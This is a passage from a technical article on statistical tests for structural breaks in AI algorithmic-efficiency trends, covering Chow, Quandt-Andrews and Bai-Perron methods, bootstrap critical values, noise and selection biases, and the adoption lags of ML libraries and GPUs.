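A kink regression also needs an exact date, whereas the Chow test splits the points into the same two groups for any date between years 4 and 5. Moving the kink to year 4 raises t to 3.40, and moving it to year 5 lowers t to 2.99. The conclusion is the same in both cases here, but it might change if the result were closer.

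A test can also detect a break without measuring its size precisely. The 95% interval for the slope change runs from 0.22 to 1.36 doublings per year, so the tool could have raised the rate of progress by less than a third or nearly tripled it.

The main risk of leaving out the level term is that there really was a jump. Suppose that efficiency rises by exactly 0.75 doublings per year throughout, without noise, but jumps by three doublings after the seventh of ten points, which is about the size of Epoch AI's estimate for the transformer. A kink regression at that date has no level term to capture the jump, so it fits the higher points with a steeper line. It estimates an acceleration of 0.92 doublings per year, although there was none. Here t is about 2.0, which is not quite enough to report a break, but the fitted rate still almost doubles. If a jump is plausible, it is safer to keep the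 level term and accept the loss of power.

### When there are too few points for a second line

Real efficiency series may not have enough points on each side of the date. Splitting Hernandez and Brown's six record-setting image classifiers at TensorFlow's release leaves only two before it. A line fits two points exactly, so the estimate of noise comes only from the four after it. F is about 0.5, and the critical value is 19.0. For F to reach 19.0, the single line's RSS would have to be 20 times the two lines' combined RSS.

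The problem is worse for a recent tool, since a line through a single later point could have any slope. Chow's paper includes a second test for this situation, now called the predictive test. It fits a line to the earlier points only, then checks whether the later points are further from that line than noise would explain. With n₁ earlier points and m later ones, the statistic is

F = [(RSS all − RSS₁) / m] / [RSS₁ / (n₁ − k)]

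RSS₁ comes from a line fitted to the earlier points alone, and RSS all comes from one line fitted to every point. Dufour (1980), in *Dummy variables and predictive tests*, showed that a regression can perform the same test if it includes a separate term for each later point. These terms also let the analyst test each later point individually.

When only one data point falls after the known date, the test checks whether that point fits a forecast from the earlier ones. In the ten-point example, the first five points predict an efficiency of 3.48 doublings in year 5. The observed value is 4.5, well inside the 95% forecast interval of 1.28 to 5.68. Efficiency would have to be more than 2.2 doublings above the old trend to exceed that interval, but a doubling of the rate at year 4.5 would have added less than 0.4 doublings by year 5.

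Waiting for more data does not help the predictive test much. The next table shows the result an analyst would get by stopping at each year after the break, with critical values in brackets.

| Last year of data | Points after the break | Predictive test, F | Chow test, F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.17 (10.13) | Not possible |
| 6 | 2 | 1.12 (9.55) | 1.12 (9.55) |
| 7 | 3 | 2.60 (9.28) | 2.22 (6.94) |
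| 8 | 4 | 4.71 (9.12) | 5.87 (5.79) |
| 9 | 5 | 3.89 (9.01) | 4.97 (5.14) |

The predictive test never gets close, partly because it estimates the noise from the first five points alone. It also allows each later point its own deviation from the old line, without considering that they might all lie on a new line. Hansen reports that Chow expected his predictive test to be the weaker of the two when there are more later points than coefficients, which for a straight line means three or more. A simulation in MathWorks' *Power of the Chow Test* also found it weaker, though only modestly. The ordinary Chow test detected a small change 72% of the time and the predictive test 65%. For a large change, the figures were 97% and 94%.

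A predictive test that finds no break is weak evidence that the trend continued. MathWorks warns that later points can match the forecast on average even if the coefficients have changed. For example, a fall in level can offset a steeper slope for a while.

Another risk is that the result can depend on where the data ends. In the Chow column, the test finds the break with data up to year 8, but F falls back below the critical value when one more year is added. Someone who reran the test each year and published the first positive result would have been right in this case. But in a series with no break, every rerun is another chance of a false positive, so the analyst needs to choose the last year of data in advance, as well as the date of the break.

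## What changes when the date has to be estimated?

If a tool's release date is a poor guess for when its effect began, an analyst can try every plausible date and keep the one where two lines, one for the data before it and one for the data after, fit best. Searching for the date this way requires much stronger evidence to detect a break than testing a single date chosen in advance.

### Five chances instead of one

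If each line in the ten-point example must have at least three points, the first line can end after point 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. The Chow test gives a different F for each split.

| Split after point | Break between years | RSS of the two lines | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 2.15 | 4.14 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 1.89 | 5.11 |
| 5 (the true break) | 4 and 5 | 1.93 | 4.97 |
| 6 | 5 and 6 | 2.23 | 3.90 |
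| 7 | 6 and 7 | 1.74 | 5.84 |

The largest F is 5.84, for the date two years after the true break. This exceeds the ordinary critical value of 5.14, so an analyst who tried all five dates and reported only the largest F would claim to have found a break.

But 5.14 is the right threshold only for a single date chosen in advance. Here five dates are tested, and the statistic for any of them could exceed 5.14 by chance. If the five tests were independent, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of series with no break. The actual rate is lower because all five tests use the same ten points, so neighbouring splits tend to give similar results. With independent, normal noise, it is roughly one in six, still more than three times the stated 5%.

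### The Quandt-Andrews test

In 1960, Richard Quandt suggested calculating a break statistic at each candidate date and using the largest as the test statistic. As O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) recount in *Testing Parameter Stability*, this method remained an informal diagnostic for decades because nobody had worked out how large the maximum tends to be when there is no break. Donald Andrews worked this out in 1993, and the method is now called the Quandt-Andrews test.

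The critical values depend on how many coefficients may change and on which dates the analyst tries. Dates near either end of the series are left out, a step called trimming, because a line through a handful of points can have almost any slope. Less trimming means more dates, and so a higher critical value. A corrected table, from Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives these values for two coefficients at a 5% false positive rate:

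| Share of the series trimmed from each end | Critical value |
|---|---|
| 50% (only the midpoint is tested) | 5.97 |
| 30% | 10.34 |
| 20% | 11.26 |
| 15% | 11.72 |
| 5% | 12.80 |

The correction matters mainly for tests with eight coefficients. Andrews found that the original values for that case were too low and produced false positives about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

The table gives critical values for the Wald statistic, which for a straight line is twice F. In the ten-point example, twice the largest F is 11.69. Testing splits after points 3 to 7 trims 30% from each end, so the critical value is 10.34 and the test detects a break. An analyst who instead used the critical value for the usual 15% trimming, 11.72, would report no break.

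Also allowing splits after points 2 and 8 would not change the maximum F, since F is only 1.35 and 3.24 there, but it would raise the critical value to 11.26. The analyst therefore has to choose the trimming before looking at the data.

### Getting the critical value right for a short trend

Neither result for the ten-point example is reliable, because Andrews's critical values are asymptotic, meaning they become accurate as the number of observations grows. They also assume that the explanatory variables have no trend. An efficiency series of any length violates this assumption, because its explanatory variable is time. The critical values of a related test, the Nyblom test, also change when the equation includes a trend, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington.

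Timothy Vogelsang published critical values for breaks in trends in 1997. A more flexible option is to simulate them for the series at hand, which is known as a bootstrap. O'Reilly and Whelan describe a version that Bruce Hansen proposed in 2000, the fixed-regressor bootstrap. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random number from a normal distribution for each date, and multiply it by that date's residual. This produces an artificial series that has no break but has the same pattern of noise as the real one.
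2. Fit the original equation to the artificial series, with the same explanatory variables, and record the largest statistic over all the dates.
3. Repeat this many times. The value that only 5% of the artificial series exceed is the critical value.

Because the artificial series keep the original dates, the critical value takes account of the trend and of how few points there are.

If the noise in the ten-point example is independent, normal and equally large throughout, the correct critical value is an F of a little under 10 (nearly 20 on Andrews's scale), well above the observed maximum of 5.84. Noise alone would produce a maximum this large in roughly one series in seven, so a properly calibrated test finds no break.

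With a known date, fitting two lines instead of one must reduce the RSS by at least 63% to count as a break. When the analyst searches five dates, the threshold rises to about 77%. The best split here reduces the RSS by 66%, so it would count as a break only if the date had been known in advance.

Andrews's critical value of 10.34 corresponds to an F of 5.17, almost the same as the Chow test's 5.14, so applying his table to ten points gives hardly any protection against false positives from searching for the date. His table adjusts the threshold for the search but is meant for long series. The Chow value is adjusted only for the short length of the series. A short series with an unknown date needs both adjustments.

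### What simulations show about small samples

The date-search statistic has several versions, which give similar values in long series but differ widely in the ten-point example. The Lagrange multiplier version measures the improvement in fit relative to the RSS of the single line, and its largest value is 6.6. The basic Wald version uses the RSS of the two lines instead and gives 19.5. Twice F, which also adjusts for the number of coefficients, gives 11.7. All three have the same asymptotic critical value of 10.34.

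The Lagrange multiplier version could not detect a break of any size in these data. Its statistic equals the number of points times the share of the RSS that the second line removes, so with ten points it cannot exceed 10.

This version is also too cautious in longer series. El-Shagi and Giesen (2010), in *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time*, simulated series of 100 observations without a break and found that this version's false positive rate was about two thirds of the intended rate. Two variants that combine the evidence from all the dates instead of keeping only the maximum had the correct rate.

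El-Shagi and Giesen also measured how much power is lost when a test has to search for the break date. They considered breaks just large enough to be statistically significant if the analyst knew the date. When the date was unknown, even the two best variants found fewer than 40% of them. The simulated series had ten times as many points as the example, and the break was in the middle, where it is easiest to find.

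The error is in the opposite direction when a series has high persistence, which is the share of one period's deviation that carries over to the next. Diebold and Chen's *Testing structural stability with endogenous breakpoint* (1996) compared Andrews's critical values with bootstrap ones for such series. O'Reilly and Whelan extended this work by simulating 5,000 series for each case, each with 100 observations and no break. The equation predicted each value from the one before, and the test allowed both coefficients to change. It should have reported a break 10% of the time.

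| Persistence | Andrews's critical values | Fixed-regressor bootstrap | Sieve bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 16% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 29% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 41% | 39% | 13% |

With persistence of 0.95, Andrews's critical values gave false positives four times as often as intended. Hansen's bootstrap was hardly better, because its artificial series do not reproduce the persistence. Diebold and Chen recommended the sieve bootstrap, which reproduces the persistence by fitting the equation without a break, then building each artificial series step by step from the fitted equation and randomly drawn residuals.

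The size of the problem for efficiency data depends on how much persistence remains after removing the trend, and a series of six or ten points is too short to measure that. Simulated critical values correct for the length of the series, but their accuracy depends on the simulation's assumptions about noise.

### Searching for several breaks

Progress may have changed pace more than once, for example if the transformer and a software library each had an effect. The standard method for this case comes from Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, who published the theory in 1998. The method divides the series into segments, fits a separate line to each, and chooses the division with the lowest total RSS.

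Trying every division quickly becomes impractical. The NanoGPT speedrun has 77 records, and there are more than 18 million ways to place five breaks among them. But every division is made up of stretches of consecutive points, and 77 points contain only 3,003 different stretches. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) presents an algorithm that calculates the RSS of each stretch once, then builds up the answer one break at a time, a technique called dynamic programming. The best division with two breaks must consist of a final segment and the best one-break division of everything before it, so the computer can reuse the one-break results. The number of lines to fit grows at most with the square of the number of points, however many breaks the analyst allows.

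Adding breaks always reduces the RSS, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. One option is to test m breaks against m + 1 sequentially. The analyst first tests no break against one. If that break is significant, they test each of the resulting segments for another, and continue until no further break is significant.

Another rule is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a penalty for each estimated quantity:

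BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + p × ln(n)

Here n is the number of points and p counts the coefficients and the break dates. The analyst chooses the number of breaks with the lowest BIC. In the ten-point example, the best divisions give the following:

| Breaks | Split after point | RSS | p | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 5.12 | 2 | −2.1 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.74 | 5 | −6.0 |
| 2 | 3 and 7 | 1.40 | 8 | −1.3 |

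BIC selects the right number of breaks but dates the break two years late. The correct count means little, because BIC is not designed to keep false positives at 5%. With ten points, it selects one break over none whenever the largest F statistic is above about 3.0, which happens from noise alone in roughly a third of series with a constant rate of progress.

Bai and Perron's method also requires a minimum segment length, often 15% of the series. That is too short for very short series, since 15% of ten points is 1.5, so the next table uses a minimum of three points per segment.

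| Points in the series | 15% of the points | Minimum segment | Dates tried for a single break | Most breaks possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| 77 | 11.6 | 12 | 54 | 5 |

The minimum segment length prevents the search from placing a break near the end of the series, however sharply progress accelerated. The excluded period is about two years with ten annual points and about four years with 30. In the speedrun, it is the last 11 records, which cover a little over three months at the average pace of one every nine days. A series with frequent observations is therefore much better suited to studying a recent tool.

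The evidence on this method in small samples is also discouraging. Antoshin, Berg and Souto (2008), in *Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples*, report that it works well in large samples, but that its false positive rate and power are substantially distorted in smaller ones. They recommend simulating new critical values for each sample, and found that this performed much better for most kinds of series with as few as 50 observations. Of the efficiency series with dated values, only the speedrun has at least 50.

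Prodan (2008), in *Potential Pitfalls in Determining Multiple Structural Changes*, found that the standard critical values can badly distort the false positive rate in persistent series. Bootstrap critical values corrected this, but the sequential method still had little power when the breaks went in opposite directions. A temporary speed-up produces such breaks because the slope rises and then falls back. A single break fits such a series poorly, so the sequential method may stop at the first step and report no breaks. An analyst who expects a tool to cause a temporary speed-up should therefore also test directly for two breaks.

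The method also cannot make two lines with different slopes meet, according to Estima, although it can fit separate lines or lines with the same slope and different levels. An analyst looking for an acceleration without a jump has to run a kink regression at each date instead, and simulate the critical value for that search.

### How precisely can the data date a break?

To attribute a break to a tool, an analyst has to date the break as well as detect it. If the confidence interval for the break date covers the releases of both TensorFlow and the transformer, the analyst can't use it to distinguish between them. An interval that wrongly excludes either release is worse, because it appears to settle the question.

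The usual confidence intervals for a break date come from a method Bai published in 1997. They are centred on the best-fitting date, and their width depends on the noise and the size of the break. For a change in the average level of a series, the width is proportional to the noise variance divided by the square of the change, apart from a small rounding allowance, so halving the change makes the interval about four times as wide.

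That formula assumes a break so large that any reasonable test would be certain to detect it, leaving only its exact position in doubt. The breaks that researchers argue about are usually smaller. Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break*, calculated how often the nominal 95% intervals contain the true date when the break is in the middle of the series:

| Chance that a standard test detects the break | Chance that the 95% interval contains its date |
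|---|---|
| 44% | 56% |
| 95% | 86% |
| Almost 100% | 93% |

Even when a test is almost sure to find a break, the 95% confidence interval for the break's date misses the true date 14% of the time instead of 5%. Breaks nearer the ends of the series are harder to date. For a small break a fifth of the way through, the interval missed the true date 52% of the time.

Elliott and Müller use American economic growth to show how large a break must be. In 180 quarters of data, the growth rate would have to change by more than 3.5 percentage points per year before the usual interval became reasonably accurate. A one-point change would matter a great deal to the economy but would be far too small for this method.

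The intervals can also depend on the software used to compute them. In *Validating multiple structural change models*, Zeileis and Kleiber repeated Bai and Perron's published examples in different software. They confirmed most of the findings but could not reproduce some of the intervals for the break dates, apparently because of a numerical problem in the original software.

Elliott and Müller construct the confidence set differently. For each possible date, the analyst assumes that the break happened then and tests for a break at any other time. The set consists of the dates for which the test finds no significant evidence of another break. It contains the true date about as often as its stated confidence level implies, whether the break is large or small, but it may have gaps and is often wide. Chang and Perron (2015), in *A comparison of alternative methods to construct confidence intervals*,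 found that its coverage was by far the most accurate of the methods they compared. In some cases with correlated errors, though, the set grew to nearly the whole sample as the break became larger, when it should have narrowed.

A third approach keeps every date at which the lines fit nearly as well as at the best date. *GLS estimation and confidence sets for the date of a single break* (2023) applies a version of this likelihood-ratio method to series with trends. In its simulations, the sets had good coverage and remained short enough to be useful, even for small breaks and highly persistent errors. That makes it the most promising choice for efficiency data, although it cannot make up for the lack of information in a very short series.

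In the ten-point example, the RSS differs so little between the five splits that a 95% likelihood-ratio set would include them all. The data therefore don't narrow the date any further than the range the analyst chose to search.

An error in the date also changes the apparent shape of the break. The true rate doubled, with no jump. At the best-fitting date, two years after the true one, the fitted slopes are 0.83 and 1.20 doublings per year instead of 0.66 and 1.45, with a jump of about 1.6 doublings between the lines. An analyst who trusted that date would conclude that a one-time improvement had brought more than a year's progress and that the rate had risen by less than half.

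## What kinds of noise produce false breaks or hide real ones?

Every critical value applied to the ten-point example so far assumes independent errors around a straight trend. Real efficiency estimates probably meet neither condition, and researchers introduce further errors through how they select models and adjust for compute.

### Errors that carry over from one model to the next

Successive models share code, training data and tuning habits, so if an estimate is too favourable for one model, it is probably too favourable for the next. Let r be the correlation between one error and the next, and suppose it fades geometrically, so that errors two years apart have a correlation of r². In a long series, the variance of the average error is then larger than the formula for independent errors implies, by a factor of

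(1 + r) / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the factor is 3. For a series of ten points, it is 2.6, so ten estimates give about as much information about the average as four independent ones.

When r is 0.5, the false positive rate of the slope test on ten points rises from 5% to about 20%, for two reasons. The difference between the two slopes varies about 45% more than the test assumes, and the test underestimates the noise by about half because each fitted line absorbs part of any run of similar errors. Negative correlation, where a high estimate tends to precede a low one, has the opposite effect and can hide a real break.

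Ten points are too few to estimate r from the residuals and correct for it. In the ten-point example, the residuals from the two lines give an r of −0.49. Putting that into the formula would cut the variance by two thirds and make the break look far more certain than it is. The residuals from the single line give +0.23, because fitting one straight line to data with a bend leaves several consecutive residuals on the same side.

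The true correlation is hard to infer from either number. A line fitted to five points passes close to most of them, so the residuals tend to alternate in sign. The two-line estimate of r averages −0.4 when the noise is independent and about −0.3 when the true r is 0.5, and individual estimates vary by far more than that difference. The sieve bootstrap and other standard corrections also start from an estimated correlation, so they have the same problem.

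With so few points, it is more useful to calculate how large r would have to be to overturn the result. In the ten-point example, the slope test detected the break with a t of 3.12, above the critical value of 2.45. A true correlation of about 0.25 would be enough to bring t below that value.

### Trends that wander

Correlated errors fade, but some surprises may never do so. Once researchers publish a better training method, later models can use it too, so an unusually productive year raises the whole series from then on. The simplest description of such a series is a random walk with drift:

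y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + e_t

Here y is efficiency in doublings, μ is the average gain per year (the drift), and e is that year's surprise. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, fitted a version of this model to the costs of 53 technologies, with some correlation between successive surprises. When they used the model to forecast later costs from earlier data, it predicted the size of its forecast errors well.

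That evidence is about costs, but the reasoning seems to carry over to algorithms. It fits the NanoGPT speedrun especially well because each record starts from the previous record's code, so the logarithm of the training time is a running total of reductions.

A random walk can stray from any straight line for years, so two lines may fit much better than one even if the drift never changed. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995) showed in *Spurious Break* that the usual method for dating a break can then place one near the middle of a series that has none. In a series from 2012 to 2023, the middle is 2017, the year the transformer appeared, so it would be easy to attribute the false break to the transformer. Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996) found in *Spurious number of breaks* that BIC selects too many breaks in such series. They suggest that BIC can also approximate what a person would infer from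 the graph, so judging by eye is no safer.

If efficiency follows a random walk with constant drift, more data make false breaks more common. The slope test at a fixed date midway through the series reports a break in about a third of ten-point series and about 80% of 77-point series, the length of the speedrun.

An analyst who knew that the series was a random walk could fix this by comparing the average yearly gain before and after the break date. In the ten-point example, leaving out the gain that straddles the break, the average is 0.60 doublings before and 1.28 after. The t-statistic is 1.02, against a critical value of 2.45, so this test finds no significant break in the same data where the slope test found one.

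That comparison is a poor test if the noise is really measurement error around a straight line. An estimate that is too high raises one year's gain and lowers the next, so the gains look much noisier than the trend is, and the test misses real breaks. Kejriwal and Perron (2010), in *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend*, describe a circular problem in which the analyst needs to know whether the noise is a random walk to test for a break, but an undetected break can distort the tests for a random walk.

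Perron and Yabu (2007), in *Testing for Shifts in Trend with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component*, designed a test that works in both cases. It has four steps:

1. Fit the trend with a break at a candidate date, and estimate the persistence of the errors, a. This estimate tends to be too low, especially when the true value is near 1, so correct it upward.
2. If the corrected estimate is close enough to 1, set it to exactly 1. Kejriwal and Perron count a gap of up to 1/√n as close, which is 0.09 for 120 points.
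3. Subtract a times the previous value from each value of the series, and do the same to the terms of the equation. With a = 0 this leaves the original data, and with a = 1 it gives the gains from one period to the next. Values in between give a compromise.
4. Calculate the Wald statistic for a break in the transformed data. If the date is unknown, repeat this for every admissible date and combine the results in an average that gives most weight to the strongest ones.

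Rounding a to 1 makes the test behave almost the same for both kinds of noise. For example, Kejriwal and Perron report that with 15% trimming, the 5% critical value for a second slope change is 2.19 if the errors fade and 2.22 if they follow a random walk. The analyst can therefore use the larger value without knowing which case applies. Perron and Yabu report that in many cases the test has nearly as much power as one that uses the true persistence.

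Breaks are harder to find when the noise is a random walk. Kejriwal and Perron simulated series whose slope changed at the midpoint by half the standard deviation of the random shock in each period. With 120 points and noise with a persistence of 0.5, their procedure never missed the break. With random-walk noise, it found no break in 32% of series with 120 points and 6% of series with 240.

The simulations included no series shorter than 120 points, so they provide little evidence that the test is reliable for an efficiency series. When two lines are fitted to ten points, the uncorrected estimate of persistence averages about −0.3 even for a true random walk, nearly the same as for moderately correlated errors. The bias correction can shift that estimate but cannot supply information missing from the data. The speedrun has enough points to make the test worth trying, but its records come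 at irregular intervals, and the test assumes regular ones.

### Keeping only the record-setters

A frontier series keeps only the models that set a new record when they appeared, so the intervals between them are typically irregular. Four of Hernandez and Brown's six records date from 2017 to 2019. Efficiency growth accelerated from 0.7 doublings per year between AlexNet and MobileNet v1 to 1.0 per year between MobileNet v1 and EfficientNet-b0. An analyst who numbers the records from one to six instead of using their dates no longer measures a rate of progress, and would see a slowdown in the same data because the gain per record falls from 1.7 doublings to 0.7.

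The number of models released still has an effect when dates are used, because the best of many models is usually further ahead of the typical one than the best of a few. The next table shows the best model's average lead over the typical one if the models released in a year have a standard deviation of one doubling, which is about the scatter among Hernandez and Brown's 16 classifiers.

| Models released per year | Average lead of the best over a typical model, in doublings |
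|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 |

If the number of releases rises from 4 to 16 per year, the best model gains 0.74 doublings even if the typical model improves no faster. That gain equals a full year of progress at the starting rate in the ten-point example. If releases grow over a few years and then level off, the frontier series shows a spurt, which is also the pattern a useful tool is most likely to produce. A drop in releases can similarly hide a real acceleration.

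An analyst can't tell from a frontier series whether new records came from more attempts or better ones. This is a serious problem when studying software libraries. A library that makes code easier to write may well increase the number of models that researchers publish, and an analyst may or may not want to count the resulting records as faster progress.

Measurement errors affect the frontier too. An overestimate is more likely than an underestimate to set a record. Accurate estimates of later models may then fail to beat it, which delays the next record and looks like a slowdown.

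The simplest remedy is to fit the trend to every model, though this adds scatter. An analyst who needs the frontier can draw the same number of models at random from each year before choosing the best. The analyst can also simulate constant progress with the actual number of releases per year, keep only the records, and take the critical value from those simulated series.

Including every model still leaves a choice that the analyst does not control: laboratories decide how much compute and data each model gets. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines what happens if they decide after seeing how good their algorithms are. He simplifies the language-model equation to

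ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − βε

L is the model's prediction error, D is the amount of training data, Y is the year and B is a constant. The last term, ε, is how much better a laboratory's algorithms are than usual for that year, which the analyst cannot observe. The rate of progress is β_year/β.

If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes the whole improvement to the data, so it overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress. Whitfill also gives a reason to expect these laboratories to use less data, since one with much better algorithms can release the leading model without much data and has little incentive to use more.

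Whitfill simulated positive and negative correlations between dataset size and hidden quality, using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' data. True progress was set at 45% per year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns that these estimates depend heavily on how much hidden quality varies.

Some evidence suggests that the bias is large. Experiments with fixed algorithms put β at around 0.37, but the historical data gave about 0.04. Using the historical value would overstate progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their dataset.

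A constant bias matters less for a break test than a change in the bias. If laboratories started to scale up regardless of how good their algorithms were, the correlation between compute and algorithm quality would shift towards zero, and the estimated rate of progress would change even if the true rate did not. Whitfill proposes assigning compute or algorithms at random in experiments, or finding an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories used without affecting their algorithms.

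### Errors in the compute adjustment

Errors in the compute slope k, the capability gained from a given increase in compute, also matter mainly when something changes. Suppose efficiency grows by 1.5 doublings per year and training compute by 2, and the analyst's k is 20% too low. Efficiency then seems to grow by 3.5/0.8 − 2, or about 2.4 doublings per year instead of 1.5. The error is the same every year, so it cancels when the analyst compares the rates before and after a tool's release.

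The cancellation depends on steady growth in compute. If compute growth rises to 3 doublings per year, the apparent rate becomes 4.5/0.8 − 3, or 2.6, and the analyst sees a small acceleration that did not happen. A change in k can cause a larger error. If the analyst's value is right for the first half of the series and 20% too low for the second, the apparent rate jumps from 1.5 to 2.4 doublings per year, a larger acceleration than the real one in the ten-point example.

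Changes in how progress is measured have similar effects. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that researchers may have adopted more favourable ways of evaluating their models over time. A gradual shift would raise the measured rate of progress throughout, while a sudden one would look like a jump. Raising the accuracy target can also create a break. At Erdil and Besiroglu's estimated rates, a series that used a 60% target in its early years and 84% later would speed up from 1.6 to 2.2 doublings per year.

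### Algorithms that pay off at scale

A new algorithm can change how much capability extra compute brings, so a change in k is not necessarily an error. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is the most direct attempt to measure this. Gundlach and colleagues first replaced the modern components of a small transformer (3.6 million parameters) with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements were small. A newer activation function (the formula that each artificial neuron applies) cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and changes to the learning-rate schedule cut it by less than 5%.

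They then trained models of many sizes to see how quickly the error fell as compute grew. They compared a modern transformer, a transformer in the style of 2017, and an LSTM, the type of network that was standard for language before the transformer. Each followed a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The two transformers improve with scale at nearly the same rate, so the changes between them save about the same share of compute at any size. The LSTM improves more slowly, so with these exponents the transformer's advantage over it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

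At the scale of the experiments, the improvements they tested saved a factor of 7.9 in total. Extending the curves to the paper's compute budget for 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives much larger savings:

| Change | Saving in compute | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 8.5 |
| Better balance of model size and training data | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
| All other tested improvements | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
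| Total | 3,360 times | 11.7 |

The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, make up 88% of the total gain, measured in doublings. The paper's figure for the 2025 frontier is 91%. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

In a break test, a change in compute growth can therefore look like a change in algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues find that for a sequence of transformers that change only by growing with compute, efficiency measured against LSTMs rises by about 63% per year, or 0.7 doublings. If compute grew twice as fast, that rate would rise to 1.4 doublings per year, almost exactly the acceleration in the ten-point example. The same sequence shows no progress when measured against a standard transformer.

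In an extreme version from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. Dividing capability by compute, the usual way to calculate efficiency, gives min(A, T). Whenever T is smaller than A, the "efficiency" series equals the compute series, so any break in it is a break in compute.

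Gundlach and colleagues give evidence that the usual calculation is misspecified, but it is not conclusive because the curves extend far beyond the data. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the 3,360-fold total would range from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations.

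The LSTM curve is the weakest part of the evidence. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap between the two, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran no experiments on training data, and they calculated the gain from balancing model size and data from published formulas instead of measuring it. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size, because the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant they tried.

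An easy safeguard is to run the same break test on training compute. If growth in compute and growth in efficiency changed at about the same time, the efficiency series alone cannot show whether the algorithms improved faster. A fuller remedy is to measure every gain at the same amount of compute and against the same reference algorithm. That would require training old designs at modern scale, which is expensive, and for a network like the LSTM, researchers would first have to work out how to scale it well.

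## How far do adoption lags blur the date?

The adoption lag is the time from a tool's release to its use in the research that a series records. During that time, researchers have to get the tool, learn it, finish the projects they started with the old one, and publish something new. The best-known libraries and GPUs took roughly one to three years to become common. A test at the release date leaves out this lag, because it assumes that progress changes pace on that day.

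### Which release date?

The table lists the tools an analyst might test. Theano, Caffe and Keras are software libraries for building neural networks, like TensorFlow and PyTorch. cuDNN is Nvidia's collection of fast kernels, and the last four entries are Nvidia GPUs.

| Tool | Announced | Generally available |
|---|---|---|
| Theano | No clear launch; development began around 2007 | By 2010 |
| Caffe | Late 2013 | Late 2013 |
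| cuDNN | September 2014 | September 2014 |
| Keras | March 2015 | March 2015 |
| TensorFlow | November 2015 | November 2015 |
| PyTorch, first release | January 2017 | January 2017 |
| PyTorch 1.0 | May 2018 | December 2018 |
| PyTorch 2.0 | December 2022 | March 2023 |
| P100 | April 2016 | June 2016 in Nvidia's own server, early 2017 from other makers |
| V100 | May 2017 | About September 2017 |
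| A100 | May 2020 | May 2020 |
| H100 | March 2022 | About October 2022 |

For hardware, the release date is a better date to test than the announcement date, because nobody can run experiments on a chip that Nvidia has only announced. Epoch AI defines a chip's release as the day when customers could first rent, use or buy it, not counting pre-orders. The A100 was announced and released on the same day, 14 May 2020, while the H100 was released about seven months after it was announced.

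Software release dates can be ambiguous. *PyTorch* (2019), the developers' paper on the library, puts the initial release in January 2017, but alpha versions were on GitHub in 2016. The library also kept changing, going from version 1.0 to 1.3.1 in about a year and gaining several significant features, according to Bytepawn's *Pytorch in 2019*. An analyst can defend testing any of the three PyTorch dates in the table, so it is important to pick one before looking at the efficiency data.

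### How quickly researchers switched libraries

Interest in a new library can rise much faster than its use. *Should I use TensorFlow* (2016) reports that TensorFlow had around ten times as many Google searches as rival libraries just after its release. By mid-March 2016, it had only about twice as many as Theano.

Conference papers are better evidence of use. In *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*, an article in The Gradient, Horace He searched the papers of major conferences for mentions of PyTorch and TensorFlow. The shares below come from his counts for five conferences and cover only papers he assigned to one library or the other.

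| Conference | Field | PyTorch's share, 2018 | PyTorch's share, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | Computer vision | 41% | 69% |
| NAACL | Language | 26% | 76% |
| ACL | Language | 43% | 76% |
| ICLR | General | 31% | 57% |
| ICML | General | 37% | 57% |
| All five | | 38% | 67% |

If the share rose steadily between the two years, PyTorch passed 50% in late 2018, almost two years after its first release. KDnuggets' *OpenAI is Adopting PyTorch… They Aren’t Alone* (2020) reports that 166 papers at NeurIPS 2019 used PyTorch and 74 used TensorFlow, a similar share of 69% for PyTorch.

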